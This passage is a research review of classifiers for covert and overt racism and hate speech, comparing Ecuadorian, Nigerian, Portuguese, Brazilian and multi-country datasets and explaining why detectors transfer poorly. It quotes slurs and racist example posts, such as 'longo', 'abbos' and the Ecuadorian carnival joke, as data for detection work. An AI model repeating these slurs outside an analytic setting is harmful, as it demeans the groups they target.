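| --- | --- | --- |
| No-difference racism | Denies that someone is really indigenous | An indigenous leader is a mestizo who "disguises as indígena" |
| Attacks on capabilities | Presents indigenous people as ignorant or unable | Their organisation should work on "getting them out of their ignorance" |
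| Infantilisation | Treats them as dependants whom others lead or must protect | Leaders "use the indigenas" for their own benefit |
| Hygienic racism | Calls them unclean, literally or metaphorically | "we will play carnaval with the indigenas, they fear water" |
| Ventriloquism | Claims that someone else is speaking through them | "The indigenas are stooges" |

The carnival joke relies on the Ecuadorian custom of throwing water at one another during carnival to imply that indigenous people don't wash. Hygienic racism also includes calling protesters "terrorists" or "criminals", words that have no racial meaning in most other sentences.

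In this scheme, overt racism covers traditional slurs, insults that mention indigenous identity, aggressive language containing the word "indio", racist idioms, and violence or calls for it. The word "indio" alone doesn't count as overt racism, because indigenous Ecuadorians have long reclaimed it.

The distinction between covert and overt racism differs slightly from the one between implicit and explicit hate. A tweet about getting indigenous people "out of their ignorance" names the group and openly calls its members ignorant. Ocampo and colleagues, who count literally hateful wording as explicit even without a slur, might well have called it explicit hate. A score for covert racism in Ecuador therefore covers some posts that other researchers would class as explicit, the easier category.

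The tweets came from two collections. One covers the indigenous protests of October 2019 and contains 168,933 unique tweets. The other contains 154,630 unique tweets from 2018 to 2021 that mention the indigenous community. For labelling, the researchers drew a third of the tweets at random, a third from those containing "indígena" or "indio", and a third from those with other words that people associate with indigenous Ecuadorians.

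Two hired coders first practised on 500 tweets and discussed their disagreements with the researchers, who revised the codebook. After a second round of 500, the coders labelled 2,750 tweets independently and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.9. A tweet counted as covertly or overtly racist only if both coders agreed. This produced 2,187 non-racist tweets, 1,035 covertly racist ones and 501 overtly racist ones.

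This agreement is very high for such a subtle category, and far higher than crowd workers reached on the six classes of the Implicit Hate Corpus. The annotators' training probably explains much of the difference. High agreement shows that people can learn to apply the codebook consistently, but not that Ecuadorians in general, or indigenous Ecuadorians in particular, would label the texts the same way.

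### Teaching the encoder local words

The model starts from XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual encoder from Facebook with a vocabulary of 250,002 tokens. The vocabulary lacked some Ecuadorian terms, and others had the wrong meaning. "Longo" is a slur in Ecuador, but according to Dávila Gordillo and colleagues, it appeared in the pretraining text only as the Portuguese word for "long".

They added 20 tokens, including "longo", "guangudo", "cholo" and "poncho dorado" (literally "golden poncho"). They chose the tokens based on their knowledge of Ecuador and what they had seen while labelling. Some are abbreviated insults, which users write partly to avoid Twitter's filters.

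A new token normally starts with a vector of random numbers. The researchers replaced it with the average of the vectors of n existing words with a similar use:

starting vector = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) / n

The embedding for one added vulgar insult, for example, started as the average of the embeddings for four existing insults. The encoder therefore treated the new word as an insult from the start, but had not yet learned whom Ecuadorians use it against.

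The researchers supplied that information by further pretraining the encoder on another 1.7 million unlabelled tweets, posted between January 2018 and December 2020, that contained "indio", "indígena", "longo", "guangudo" or "yunda". This training adjusted the vectors of the new tokens to fit the contexts in which Ecuadorians use them. It also changed the vectors of existing words that were rare in the original text but common in the tweets. Many of the tweets must be harmless, since "indígena" is a neutral word, although Dávila Gordillo and colleagues at one point call the 1.7 million tweets racist.

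Finally, they fine-tuned the encoder on the labelled tweets to classify each as "non-racist", "covert" or "overt". They made four passes through the data, with a batch size of 32 and a learning rate of 0.00002. They call the finished model XLM-R-Racismo.

### How well the Ecuadorian model works

Dávila Gordillo and colleagues tested the models with ten-fold cross-validation. They divided the labelled tweets into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and rotated until they had tested on every part. They repeated the procedure ten times and averaged the results. The table shows F1 for each class.

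| Model | Non-racist | Covert | Overt | Macro F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | 0.839 | 0.407 | 0.748 | 0.665 |
| SVM | 0.862 | 0.514 | 0.789 | 0.722 |
| CNN with Word2Vec vectors | 0.843 | 0.528 | 0.697 | 0.689 |
| Bi-LSTM with GloVe vectors | 0.857 | 0.569 | 0.775 | 0.733 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 0.876 | 0.733 | 0.771 | 0.794 |
| XLM-R-Racismo | 0.915 | 0.805 | 0.818 | 0.846 |

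The first two models use word counts. The next two are older neural networks that give each word the same starting vector in every sentence.

The simple SVM does slightly better than XLM-RoBERTa on overt racism, presumably because slurs and insults are enough to identify it. On covert racism, XLM-RoBERTa finds 76% of the tweets while logistic regression finds 30%, and XLM-RoBERTa's F1 is 22 points higher than the SVM's. On the Implicit Hate Corpus, BERT led the word-count models by only 4.5 points. The two gaps aren't strictly comparable, since this XLM-RoBERTa is a much larger model than BERT and the Ecuadorian task has three classes. Even so, they suggest that a model can recognise less of Ecuador's covert racism from vocabulary alone than it can of the implicit hate in that corpus.

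Adding the 20 local words and 1.7 million local tweets raised F1 for covert racism by another 7 points, from 0.733 to 0.805. The experiment added both at once, so it can't separate their effects.

The article reports two different F1 scores for overt racism. The text gives 0.846, a gain of 9.72% over plain XLM-RoBERTa, while the table gives 0.818. The table is almost certainly right, because 0.846 is the average of the three classes and the text later gives the score as 81.8%. The gain would then be about 6%.

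The discrepancy is larger for covert racism. Dávila Gordillo and colleagues also break down the predictions of XLM-R-Racismo for 386 tweets, roughly the size of one test part in the cross-validation. The model correctly labelled 53 of the 86 covert tweets and wrongly applied the label to 31 others, which gives an F1 of about 0.62. The score on a single part can differ from the average, but it is unlikely to differ by this much. The true figure for covert racism may therefore be below 0.805.

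The test may favour the local model in other ways. The researchers picked some of the new tokens after reading the tweets they later tested the model on. They collected the text for further pretraining from largely the same period as the test tweets, partly with the same search terms, so it may include some of those tweets, although without their labels.

As a second check, the researchers ran the model over 143,733 new tweets from the 2019 protests and labelled a sample by hand.

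| Model's label | Actually non-racist | Actually covert | Actually overt | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-racist | 214 | 1 | 0 | 215 |
| Covert | 40 | 92 | 1 | 133 |
| Overt | 21 | 10 | 96 | 127 |

Of the 133 tweets that the model labelled covertly racist, 92 (69%) were. Nearly all the others were not racist. A researcher estimating how common covert racism is could correct for this error rate, but a platform that removed posts automatically would delete about three tweets that were not racist for every seven that were covertly racist.

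The sample is less informative about the racist tweets the model misses. Flagged tweets make up a far larger share of the sample than of the full protest collection, where the model labelled about 95% of tweets non-racist. Of the 215 tweets in the sample that the model labelled non-racist, only one was racist. If this rate held for the whole collection, the model would find about 86% of the covert racism. But with only one such tweet, the sample can't rule out a rate of about 2.6%, at which the model would find only about 55%.

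Even with these errors, the results are a reason to look beyond overt racism. In the protest collection, the model labelled 7,312 tweets covert and 1,436 overt, and the ratio remains roughly five to one after correcting for false alarms. Verified accounts, which at that time belonged to public figures, officials and the media, did not post or share overt racism. Some posted covert racism, including the account of the then president, Lenín Moreno, who wrote of "indigenous terrorism and paramilitarism". Users allied with the indigenous movement accounted for 18.8% of the retweets of covertly racist messages. Some of these users questioned whether leaders who had not joined the strike were "real" indigenous people.

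The Ecuador study shows that local data are valuable, but all its models were trained on the same Ecuadorian labels. It has no model trained on broad hate speech data for comparison, so its results don't show how a model trained on the Implicit Hate Corpus would classify the carnival joke.

### Broad data applied directly to Nigeria and New Zealand

The closest thing to a direct test is *NaijaHate* (Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues, 2024), which draws on 2.2 billion tweets from users whose profiles gave a location in Nigeria. About 77% were in English and 7% in Nigerian Pidgin, an English-based creole. Four annotators, from the Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo and Fulani ethnic groups, labelled 35,976 of the tweets, with three judging each one. The targets of hate included people from the north, south or east of the country, Muslims, women and several smaller categories, so the dataset covers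 more than racism.

The study is unusual because it includes a random sample of almost 30,000 tweets, of which only 0.16%, or about 48, are hateful. Tonneau and colleagues used average precision to score models on something this rare. The model ranks all tweets from most to least likely to be hateful. For each hateful tweet, one calculates the share of hateful tweets among those ranked up to and including that one. Average precision is the mean of these shares. If a ranking has two hateful tweets, in second and fifth place, the shares are 1/2 and 2/5 and the average precision is 0.45, or 45 on a scale of 100. On that scale, a random ranking's score is about equal to the percentage of hateful tweets.

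The table compares models fine-tuned on different data. The middle column shows results on 1,965 Nigerian tweets that models trained on NaijaHate had scored highly. Half of these tweets are hateful.

| Training data | Encoder | Own held-out posts | High-scoring Nigerian tweets | Random Nigerian tweets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HateXplain (US English) | XLM-T | 84.2 | 51.8 | 0.6 |
| HerdPhobia (Nigerian, hate against Fulani herdsmen) | XLM-T | 62.0 | 68.9 | 3.3 |
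| HSCodeMix (Nigerian, protests and an election) | XLM-T | 70.5 | 63.7 | 1.9 |
| NaijaHate | XLM-R | 76.7 | 83.6 | 22.1 |
| NaijaHate | DeBERTaV3 | 82.3 | 85.3 | 29.7 |

HateXplain is a broad dataset of posts from Twitter and Gab. The model trained on it scores 84.2 on HateXplain itself but 51.8 on the high-scoring Nigerian tweets, where a random order would score about 50. It scores 0.6 on the random sample.

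The fall from 84.2 to 0.6 exaggerates the effect of changing country, because finding 48 tweets among 30,000 is difficult for any model. Even the best model that Tonneau and colleagues trained falls from above 80 to about 34. Comparing models on the same random tweets is fairer, and there training on NaijaHate gives 22 to 30 while training on HateXplain gives 0.6. A weaker encoder is unlikely to explain the difference, because XLM-T is XLM-R (XLM-RoBERTa) with further pretraining on tweets.

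Training on Nigerian data isn't enough on its own either. Models trained on the Nigerian datasets HerdPhobia and HSCodeMix do better than the HateXplain model, but they still score only 3.3 and 1.9 on random tweets. Each dataset covers one target group or a few events. NaijaHate's training data are broader, and more than half were collected by repeatedly using a model to select likely hateful tweets for annotators to check. Of the hateful tweets found this way, 72.5% contained none of the researchers' search words, compared with 7.5% of the hateful tweets in the part collected by keyword.

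Tonneau and colleagues estimate that, even with the best-performing model, moderators would have to review the 1% of Nigerian tweets ranked most likely to be hateful, about ten thousand a day, to catch 60% of hateful tweets.

This is a direct test of broad American data in another country, but not of implicit hate. The annotators labelled tweets as hateful, offensive or neutral, without separating implicit hate from explicit. The published examples are mostly explicit, such as "My hate for northern people keeps growing". A model that fails on sentences like that would probably do no better with Nigerian hints and coded language, but this is an inference.

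*Sociocultural Considerations in Monitoring Anti-LGBTQ+ Content on Social Media* (Wong, 2024) describes an older, simpler test, in which Wong applied the system built on the Davidson dataset to tweets from New Zealand. The system classified tweets containing "bugger", "digger" and "stagger" as hate speech, possibly because these words share an ending with a racial slur. These errors made rural areas appear to have more hateful and offensive language than the national average.

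Wong's 2024 experiments concern hatred of LGBTQ+ people in twelve countries, and they can't measure accuracy because they have no labelled test tweets from those countries. Wong concludes that when researchers collect training data by searching for slurs, the models rely on slurs and may miss hate without them, which also matters for detecting covert racism.

### Broad data followed by local training

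Other studies train a model on hate speech from elsewhere and then fine-tune it on local posts. They show whether training on broad data first helps, but this is only indirect evidence of how well the model would work without the local fine-tuning.

The results for France are hard to trust. Ayele, Dinter and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Racial Hate Speech Detection Using Transfer Learning*, used a list of 3,473 hate-related terms to select about 5,000 French tweets from the month after the police killing of George Floyd in May 2020. Crowd workers, nearly all living in France, labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or normal and marked which hateful tweets were racial. Agreement between the workers was low (Fleiss' kappa of 0.3), and their accuracy was 24% on 50 control tweets that experts had labelled.

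Ayele and colleagues trained CamemBERT, a French encoder, on HateXplain posts translated into French with Google Translate, and it reached an F1 of 0.57. After they fine-tuned it on the French tweets as well, F1 rose to 0.86. It isn't clear whether the 0.57 was measured on the French tweets or on translated HateXplain posts, so the 29-point difference may not be a gain from local data. The 0.86 also excludes tweets on which all three workers disagreed. With those tweets included, F1 was 0.67.

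The researchers report that the model did not classify any tweet in the test set as hate, not even those that all three workers had called hateful. Most tweets were normal, so the model could reach an F1 of 0.86 without finding any hate, and the score is therefore no evidence that it detects racism in French.

Vanetik and Mimoun (2022) had earlier labelled 2,856 French tweets as racist or not racist. Ayele and colleagues report that the best F1 in that work was 67.4% for French alone and 64.7% for a multilingual set that included English. Adding English posts didn't obviously help, but the two scores may come from different test posts. Vanetik and Mimoun found their tweets by searching for racist keywords, so the data probably lean towards explicit racism.

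Portugal offers a cleaner comparison. Ramos (2024), in *Automatic Hate Speech Detection in Portuguese Social Media*, used about 24,000 YouTube comments and 21,500 tweets about people of African descent, Roma, migrants and LGBTQ+ people. Researchers with backgrounds in linguistics and social psychology had labelled them. Ramos fine-tuned four encoders on the YouTube comments:

| Encoder | Earlier training | F1 for hate | Macro F1 |
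| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERTimbau | Brazilian Portuguese text | 0.853 | 0.744 |
| BERTimbau-hatebr | The same, then labelled Brazilian hate speech | 0.855 | 0.738 |
| mDeBERTa-hatebr | Multilingual text, then labelled Brazilian hate speech | 0.856 | 0.753 |
| HateBERTimbau | BERTimbau, then 229,103 unlabelled tweets from offensive conversations in European Portuguese | 0.871 | 0.766 |

Labelled hate speech from Brazil made almost no difference once the model had labelled examples from Portugal. Unlabelled text in the local variety of Portuguese improved the score by 1.8 points, a small but statistically significant gain. In Ecuador the corresponding gain was 7 points, for covert racism only. The Ecuadorian researchers used about seven times as many tweets, added new words to the vocabulary, and started from a multilingual encoder that was weaker in the local language.

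The F1 of 0.871 is only slightly above the 0.84 that a detector would score by flagging every comment, because 72% of the test set is hateful. Macro F1 shows more clearly that the models learned something, since the same detector would get only 0.42. On the tweets, 21% of which are hateful, the language model GPT-3.5 had the best F1, 0.50, compared with 0.34 for flagging everything. The annotators also agreed less about the tweets, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.355 against 0.546 for the YouTube comments.

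A study of European football found that earlier training on hate speech could even make a model worse at detecting racism. Santos, Santos and colleagues (2024), in *Kicking Prejudice*, collected tweets about eight European Championships, four men's and four women's, and fine-tuned several encoders to detect racism in them. Plain BERT had an F1 of 94.15. A BERT model that other researchers had fine-tuned on 16 hate speech datasets scored 87.25 and missed about a fifth of the racist tweets. However, the best model in the study was a RoBERTa with earlier training on offensive tweets, so such training did not consistently help or hurt.

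The test also doesn't measure how well a model detects covert racism. Santos and colleagues found all 1,048 racist tweets with a dictionary of racist terms and chose the 1,048 harmless ones from tweets without those terms, so the dictionary alone could separate the two groups perfectly.

### Training on local data alone

In *Automated hate speech detection in a low-resource environment*, Roberts writes that foreign datasets and methods are not effective in South Africa because of differences in language, society and politics. The claim is plausible, but Roberts argues for it without testing a foreign dataset. The study instead describes a way to collect local data cheaply.

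Roberts and a group of annotators, mostly graduate students at the University of Cape Town, first labelled 4,799 posts about protests at a high school and about farm murders. A classifier trained on these posts then picked out likely hate from a wider range of topics, including student protests over fees and the apartheid-era flag, and the group labelled another 9,115 posts. Hate made up 15.7% of the posts that the classifier rated highly and 5.9% of the rest. The method finds more hate for the same amount of labelling, but it favours the kinds of hate found in the first round.

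The annotators read each post within its conversation, which should help them recognise hints. But they followed South African equality law, under which a post had to show a clear intention to be hurtful to count as harmful. Covert racism as Dávila Gordillo and colleagues define it often shows no such intention. A tweet that infantilises a group could therefore count as racist in the Ecuadorian data and harmless in the South African data, even if both sets of annotators understood it the same way. The classifiers were decision trees using single words and word pairs, so the study doesn't show what a neural model could do with the same posts.

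In Brazil, Almeida, Gonçalves and Vasconcelos had Black researchers label posts on X for racism against Black people. BERTimbau reached an F1 of 0.83 but did no better than simpler models such as logistic regression. This is the opposite of the result for covert racism in Ecuador, but close to the result for overt racism there. This may be because most of the Brazilian examples are recognisable from their vocabulary.

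Kharitonova, Pérez-Fernández and colleagues (2025) report a similar pattern in Spanish-language communities. BETO, a Spanish version of BERT, reached an AUC of 0.94 for racism, but their analysis of the wording indicates that the models rely strongly on explicit terms and have difficulty with implicit bias. A model can therefore score high on racism detection and still miss much of the covert racism.

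Even within one country, a classifier trained on one dataset may not work well on another. Moreira, Gibrim and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Data Repositories for the Analysis and Detection of Toxicity*, trained classifiers on each of six Brazilian datasets of toxic or hateful posts and tested them on the other five. Models trained on ToLD-BR, a collection of tweets with a broad toxic vocabulary, transferred comparatively well. Those trained on OLID-BR, which consists mostly of YouTube comments and has labels centred on profanity, lost a lot of accuracy, even though its profile of offensive words resembles those of the other datasets. Some of that loss may be because 85% of OLID-BR's posts are toxic, compared with 10% to 50% in the others, so a model trained on it may flag too many posts as toxic.

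## Why does training on broad data fail to carry over?

A detector can lose accuracy on new data because the posts look different, because people label the same posts differently, or because the posts depend on knowledge the model doesn't have. Most of the losses described so far involve all three causes, and each cause has a different remedy.

Probability notation helps to separate them. Let x be a post and y its label. A labelled dataset is a sample from a joint distribution with two factors:

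P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

P(x) is how common each kind of post is, and P(y | x) is the chance that annotators give post x the label y. A fine-tuned classifier estimates P(y | x) reliably only for the kinds of posts that are common in its training data.

When P(x) changes, the texts differ from those in the training data. A model trained only on blunt statements such as "Women fabricate menopausal symptoms" may not recognise the rhetorical question "Are you sure that Islam is a peaceful religion?" as hateful, even if the same annotators would call both hateful.

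When P(y | x) changes, the same text can have different labels. *AfriHate* (Muhammad, Abdulmumin et al., 2025) reports that the Hausa word "aboki" means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south, so a tweet containing it can be harmless in one region and abusive in the other.

The Melbourne comment about African Australians, "Licorice sticks again?", is hard to classify because its text doesn't contain the background knowledge needed to understand it. People who know the code use that knowledge to judge the comment, but the model receives only the text. At best, it can learn how often those words are hateful across all the situations in which people write them. If nine in ten comments with this wording are about sweets, the best guess from the text alone is "harmless", and the model misses every coded use.

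### A dataset built from one sentence pattern

Wiegand and colleagues built a dataset of negative sentences by searching Twitter for sentences in which one of four groups (gay people, Jews, Muslims or women) is the subject of a negative verb. Because these sentences have such a narrow form, they can be used to study what happens when a classifier is applied to different kinds of text. In *On the Interaction of Identity Hate Classification and Data Bias*, Parent, Georgiades and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on these sentences and tested them on tweets with no fixed pattern.

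The freer tweets were the roughly 800 in AbuseEval that earlier annotators had marked as implicitly abusive. New annotators judged that about half of them attacked an identity group. The table shows macro F1.

| Classifier | Original dataset | Freer tweets | Freer tweets, original four groups | Freer tweets, after training on some of them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SVM | 74.3 | 53.2 | 58.3 | 64.5 |
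| Random forest | 70.6 | 51.3 | 52.4 | 71.2 |
| Naive Bayes | 73.6 | 58.6 | 65.3 | 71.4 |

Scores drop by 15 to 21 points. Random guessing would score about 50 on the freer tweets, so the SVM and the random forest learned almost nothing that carried over.

New target groups explain only part of the drop in scores. When the hateful test tweets attacked the same four groups as the training data, the classifiers still scored 8 to 18 points lower than on the original dataset. By this measure, the change of groups accounts for about 5% of the drop for the random forest, 24% for the SVM and 45% for naive Bayes.

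Parent and colleagues attribute much of the loss to the sentence pattern. That is plausible, but the task changed too. In the original dataset, a classifier separates abusive statements about a group from harmless ones. In the freer tweets, nearly all the negative examples are also abusive, but not towards an identity group. The researchers tested whether these difficult negatives caused the loss by replacing them with 403 harmless tweets. Scores fell further for two of the three classifiers and rose by about one point for naive Bayes. But the replacements came from a general collection, so they also differ from harmless statements about Jews or women.

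Finally, the researchers added 20% of the freer tweets, about 160, to the training data. Scores on the rest rose by 11 to 20 points, and two of the classifiers did about as well as they had on the original dataset. The freer tweets are therefore not much harder in themselves. The 160 tweets contain both new sentence forms and a new meaning of the label, so we can't tell which mattered more to the improvement.

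None of these classifiers is a neural model. An encoder has met questions, jokes and long sentences in pretraining, so it might lose less.

### Words that change their value between datasets

BERT has a related weakness, which is that it relies heavily on slurs and swearwords. Yin and Zubiaga (2022), in *Hidden behind the obvious*, looked for 1,532 slurs and 298 swearwords in three datasets. They converted the labels to "abuse" (which includes hate speech), "offensive" and "normal". Their counts give the following shares:

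| Dataset | Posts with a keyword | Of these, abuse | Offensive | Normal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AbuseEval | 15% | 37% | 34% | 28% |
| Davidson | 99% | 6% | 78% | 16% |
| Founta | 32% | 8% | 74% | 17% |

A model trained on AbuseEval learns that posts with a keyword are abusive more than a third of the time, but in Davidson about one in seventeen such posts is abusive.

Training on broad data fails to carry over partly because the datasets contain different kinds of text. Davidson's posts come from Twitter searches for slurs, so even among its normal posts, 96% contain a search keyword. The tweets in AbuseEval come from searches for phrases such as "you are" and "gun control", which bring in far fewer slurs.

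Differences in labelling also account for some of the failure to transfer. "Abuse" is a broad category in AbuseEval but covers only hate speech in the Founta and Davidson datasets. Labelling also differs between those two. Founta's annotators labelled a tweet hateful even though its author used a reclaimed racial slur in a friendly way, while Davidson's annotators consistently labelled similar tweets offensive. Davidson's annotators were told not to judge words in isolation, whereas Founta's initially worked from very brief definitions.

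When Yin and Zubiaga trained BERT on one dataset and tested it on another, its macro F1 was 9 to 29 points lower than that of a model trained on the second dataset. Even when trained and tested on the same dataset, BERT tended to label any post without a keyword as normal. It missed abuse without keywords more often than it wrongly flagged normal posts that contained them. Both problems remained on a new dataset, and the misses became more frequent.

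This is a problem for detecting implicit hate, even though the study crudely counts any abuse without a listed word as implicit. If much of what a model has learned is which words to flag, little of it applies to posts without those words.

There is some evidence that models transfer better when keywords and labels are less closely linked in the training data. The link is weakest in Davidson and strongest in Founta, and the model trained on Davidson did better on Founta's implicit posts than the model trained on Founta did on Davidson's. But Davidson contains only 49 abusive or offensive posts without a keyword, so the comparison rests on very few examples.

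Commercial moderation services also react to single words. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) examined how much each word contributed to their decisions on ToxiGen and found that the services focused on positive words such as "brave", "strong" and "respect". In a closer reading of the hateful posts that the services missed, positive words explained about 10% of the errors and implicit hate about 20%.

### The same labeller on three datasets

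Applying the same labeller to several datasets can reveal differences in how they were labelled. In *Self-Train, Then Buy*, Meta's language model LLaMA-3 labelled posts from Davidson, HatEval and HateXplain using the same ten prompts. Among the posts it labelled confidently, its label differed from the dataset's for 7.3% in Davidson, 24.2% in HatEval and 35.2% in HateXplain.

In HateXplain, 99% of these disagreements were posts that LLaMA-3 classified as hateful and the dataset did not. Random mistakes would go in both directions, so the model and the annotators probably used different thresholds for hate. But the study's data preparation exaggerates the contrast between datasets. It counted HateXplain posts without a majority label as "not hate" and left out offensive Davidson tweets that no annotator had called hateful.

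*xList-Hate* points out that datasets use different definitions of hate speech, which come from their guidelines. A model trained on one team's labels gets no information about how another team's definition differs.

*From Specialization to Generalization* (Edman, Dementieva and Fraser, 2026) merged 36 English datasets and found only 75 posts that one dataset labelled as hateful or offensive and another did not. This is weak evidence that the datasets agree, because a contradiction can only appear when two datasets contain the same post, and duplicates of all kinds made up less than 4% of the collection.

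### What annotators in five countries disagreed about

CREHate, the five-country dataset by Lee and colleagues, avoids this limitation because people in every country labelled the same posts. Each country's label for a post was the majority vote of five annotators there. All five countries agreed on 56.2% of posts, four agreed on another 25.5%, and the remaining 18.3% split three to two.

Labels from Australia and Britain agreed most often, on 83.7% of posts, and those from Singapore and South Africa least often, on 74.0%. Agreement tended to be lower between countries that differ more on an index of cultural norms (a correlation of −0.66), but the correlation is imprecise because it is based on only ten pairs of countries.

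Disagreement between countries also limits how well a detector can transfer. A model that reproduced Singapore's labels perfectly would match South Africa's on only 74.0% of the posts. But even for this pair, disagreement was only about seven points higher than between randomly mixed panels. At least among these five countries, differences in national judgement can therefore explain only a small part of the 10 to 30 points that detectors usually lose on a new dataset.

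Some of the divisive posts contain local slurs. One is about "special treatment" for "abbos", a slur for Aboriginal Australians. The majority in Australia, Britain and South Africa labelled it hateful, but the majority in Singapore and the United States did not, perhaps because they didn't know the word. Another post reads "A pikey calling someone uneducated", where "pikey" is a British slur for Travellers. The majority in every country except Australia labelled it hateful.

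Local annotators are sometimes more lenient than outsiders. One post from Singapore calls "the attitude of Malays being 'holier than thou'" "kinda sickening". Most annotators in Australia and Britain labelled it hateful, but most in Singapore did not. The Singaporean annotators may have read it as an ordinary complaint, or those from the ethnic majority may have overlooked prejudice against a minority. The labels don't show which, and the study didn't compare ethnic groups within Singapore.

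Lee and colleagues examined 400 of the 692 posts whose labels differed between countries and assigned each a likely reason for the difference. Ambiguity accounted for 44.3% and subjectivity for 37.5%. The most common specific reason was sarcasm, followed by annotators' personal bias on divisive topics. Posts that were hard to understand without background were more common among those collected in Australia, Britain, Singapore and South Africa than among the older, largely American ones. One post refers to "the repeal of 377A", which is hard to follow without knowing that 377A was Singapore's law against sex between men.

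Annotators can disagree about a label because some of them don't know a slur or because their values differ. These disagreements look the same in the data, but choosing annotators who know the local vocabulary removes only the first kind.

In the study, a late-2023 version of GPT-4 also labeled the posts. Its answers matched the American labels 80.6% of the time and the Singaporean labels 74.7%. Asking whether a post was hateful "in Singapore" changed some of its answers but didn't bring them closer to the Singaporean labels.

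### Where the posts and their annotators come from

For most English datasets, it is unclear whose judgement the labels represent. *From Languages to Geographies* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 75 hate speech datasets in eight languages, 29 of them in English. None of the 25 English datasets of non-synthetic text reported the origin of both its posts and its annotators, whereas both origins were known and at least partly matched for 66% of the Spanish datasets and 63% of the Arabic ones.

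The researchers used location tags and user profiles on Twitter to find out where the posts came from. Most of the English tweets they could locate came from the United States and Britain. Relative to their shares of the world's English speakers, both countries were heavily overrepresented, and India, Nigeria and Pakistan were heavily underrepresented. Twitter's user base explains much of this imbalance, since its distribution across countries closely matched that of the datasets.

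The estimate is limited because Tonneau and colleagues could determine a location for only 50,116 tweets, about 8% of all posts in the English datasets, and users in some countries may be more willing to share their location. They didn't check posts from Reddit or Gab, though they expect a similar bias there.

A skewed choice of countries changes both factors of the distribution. It leaves out groups such as the Fulani, who are a frequent target of hate in Nigeria but not in the United States or Britain. It also limits words whose meanings vary by country to the meanings they have in the chosen countries. "Paki" is a slur in Britain but a neutral abbreviation in Pakistan, and the Spanish verb "fregar" can have a misogynistic undertone in Spain that it lacks in Ecuador. A model trained on posts from Britain or Spain may therefore flag harmless posts from other countries.

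A dataset's annotators can come from a different country than its texts. About 48% of the crowd workers who labelled Founta, a largely American dataset in English, were from Venezuela, so we can't assume its labels reflect American judgements. Founta was still the better of the two broad datasets in the experiments by Bourgeade and colleagues, so this mismatch didn't make it useless.

### Transfer between languages

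If a shared background helps a model recognise hate, training data should transfer better between societies that have more in common. *When Does Hate Transfer?* (October 2026) offers some evidence. The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B separately on posts in each of 14 languages and tested every model on all 14, which gave 196 scores. They then checked which properties of the 182 pairs of different languages went with a high score.

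| Property of the pair | Spearman correlation with macro F1 |
| --- | --- |
| Similarity of the languages | 0.46 |
| Overlap in when the posts were written | 0.35 |
| Difference in the amount of hateful training data | −0.19 |

Spearman's correlation compares rankings, with 1 meaning the same order and 0 meaning no relation. Linguistic similarity, measured from structural features of the languages, is the strongest of the three predictors, with a correlation of 0.46. Squaring that gives 0.21, so linguistic similarity accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the rankings.

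Some of the best transfer occurred between unrelated languages. A model trained on Indonesian scored 79 on Persian, about the same as a model trained on Persian itself. This may be because the Persian training set contains only about 1,000 hateful posts, compared with 4,500 for Indonesian.

The researchers suggest that shared culture may also contribute. They read posts that models had classified correctly only after training on another language, and found that Arabic and Urdu data helped models detect religious and political hate in Persian. Indonesian and Malay posts shared insults, proverbs and religious reproaches. The researchers didn't measure culture, so they present its role as a hypothesis. Culture is also hard to separate from language, since speakers of similar languages often live near each other.

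Transfer between English, French, German and Spanish was good, but all four datasets come from the same compilation and cover the same years, so the result may partly reflect how the datasets were built.

The missing knowledge can be historical. One Chinese post says that the Yang family ruined the reputation of the Tang emperor Minghuang, a reference meant to discredit women. The model trained on Spanish had difficulty with such posts, although it caught many open insults to feminists. The model trained on Korean did much better. It can hardly have learned Tang history from about 3,000 Korean posts, so it may have known the story from pretraining and learned from those posts to expect attacks on women.

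Models detected open hate in other languages more easily than implicit hate. The Persian-trained model detected a French post telling a "filthy race" to die, but the Urdu-trained model often missed sarcasm in Bengali that the Bengali-trained model detected.

These observations suggest that implicit hate transfers worse than explicit hate, but the researchers couldn't test this fully. Only some of the 14 datasets mark which posts are implicit, and the study reduced all labels to "hate" and "not hate", so it has no separate score for implicit hate in each language pair, only examples the researchers picked by hand. When most of the hateful posts in a dataset are explicit, transfer can look good even if the model misses nearly all the implicit ones.

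Missing knowledge also affects transfer within English. *Lost in Moderation* describes commercial services that missed hate when a post named its target with a term they didn't recognise. Yin and Zubiaga's 2021 review cites a study in which 43% of the toxic tweets that models missed contained rare or unknown words. These words didn't necessarily cause the errors, since many correctly classified tweets contain them too.

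### Would more data help?

Collecting more posts with the same search terms and annotators would let the model learn P(y | x) more precisely for the kinds of posts that this method finds. That would help with anything present but rare in the data, such as implicit hate against LGBTQIA people in the Implicit Hate Corpus. It would not help with forms of hate that the search never finds. For example, a search for sentences in which a group is the subject of a negative verb would not find rhetorical questions, however many sentences it collected.

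The measured gains from more varied training data are small, although variety should help. Yin and Zubiaga trained BERT on two of three datasets together and tested it on the third. Compared with training on the better of the two alone, this raised macro F1 by 2.7 points on AbuseEval and 0.7 on Founta, and lowered it by 0.5 on Davidson. Their earlier review found that the amount of data matters little when studies carefully control for other factors.

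Adding dissimilar data can even make detection worse. *When Does Hate Transfer?* pooled the training data from all 14 languages, about 97,000 posts. Compared with training on a single language, the score fell from 80 to 64 for Persian and from 78 to 62 for Malay, although it rose slightly for English and Spanish. With 2,000 posts from every language, Persian still scored only 67 and Malay 63, so the larger languages' greater share of the data doesn't fully explain the drop.

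More data of the same kind can't resolve differences in labelling. Training a model on more posts labelled in Singapore would bring it closer to Singapore's judgements, but its agreement with South Africa's would still level off near 74%. Only labels from the place or platform where the model will be used can correct this.

A few hundred such labels make a clear difference. In *Self-Train, Then Buy*, BERT trained on one English dataset had a mean AUC of 0.672 on another. Further training on 200 labelled posts from the new dataset raised the AUC to 0.765, and 2,000 posts raised it to 0.891. Training BERT on its own predictions for the new posts, instead of new labels, lowered the AUC from 0.672 to 0.647.

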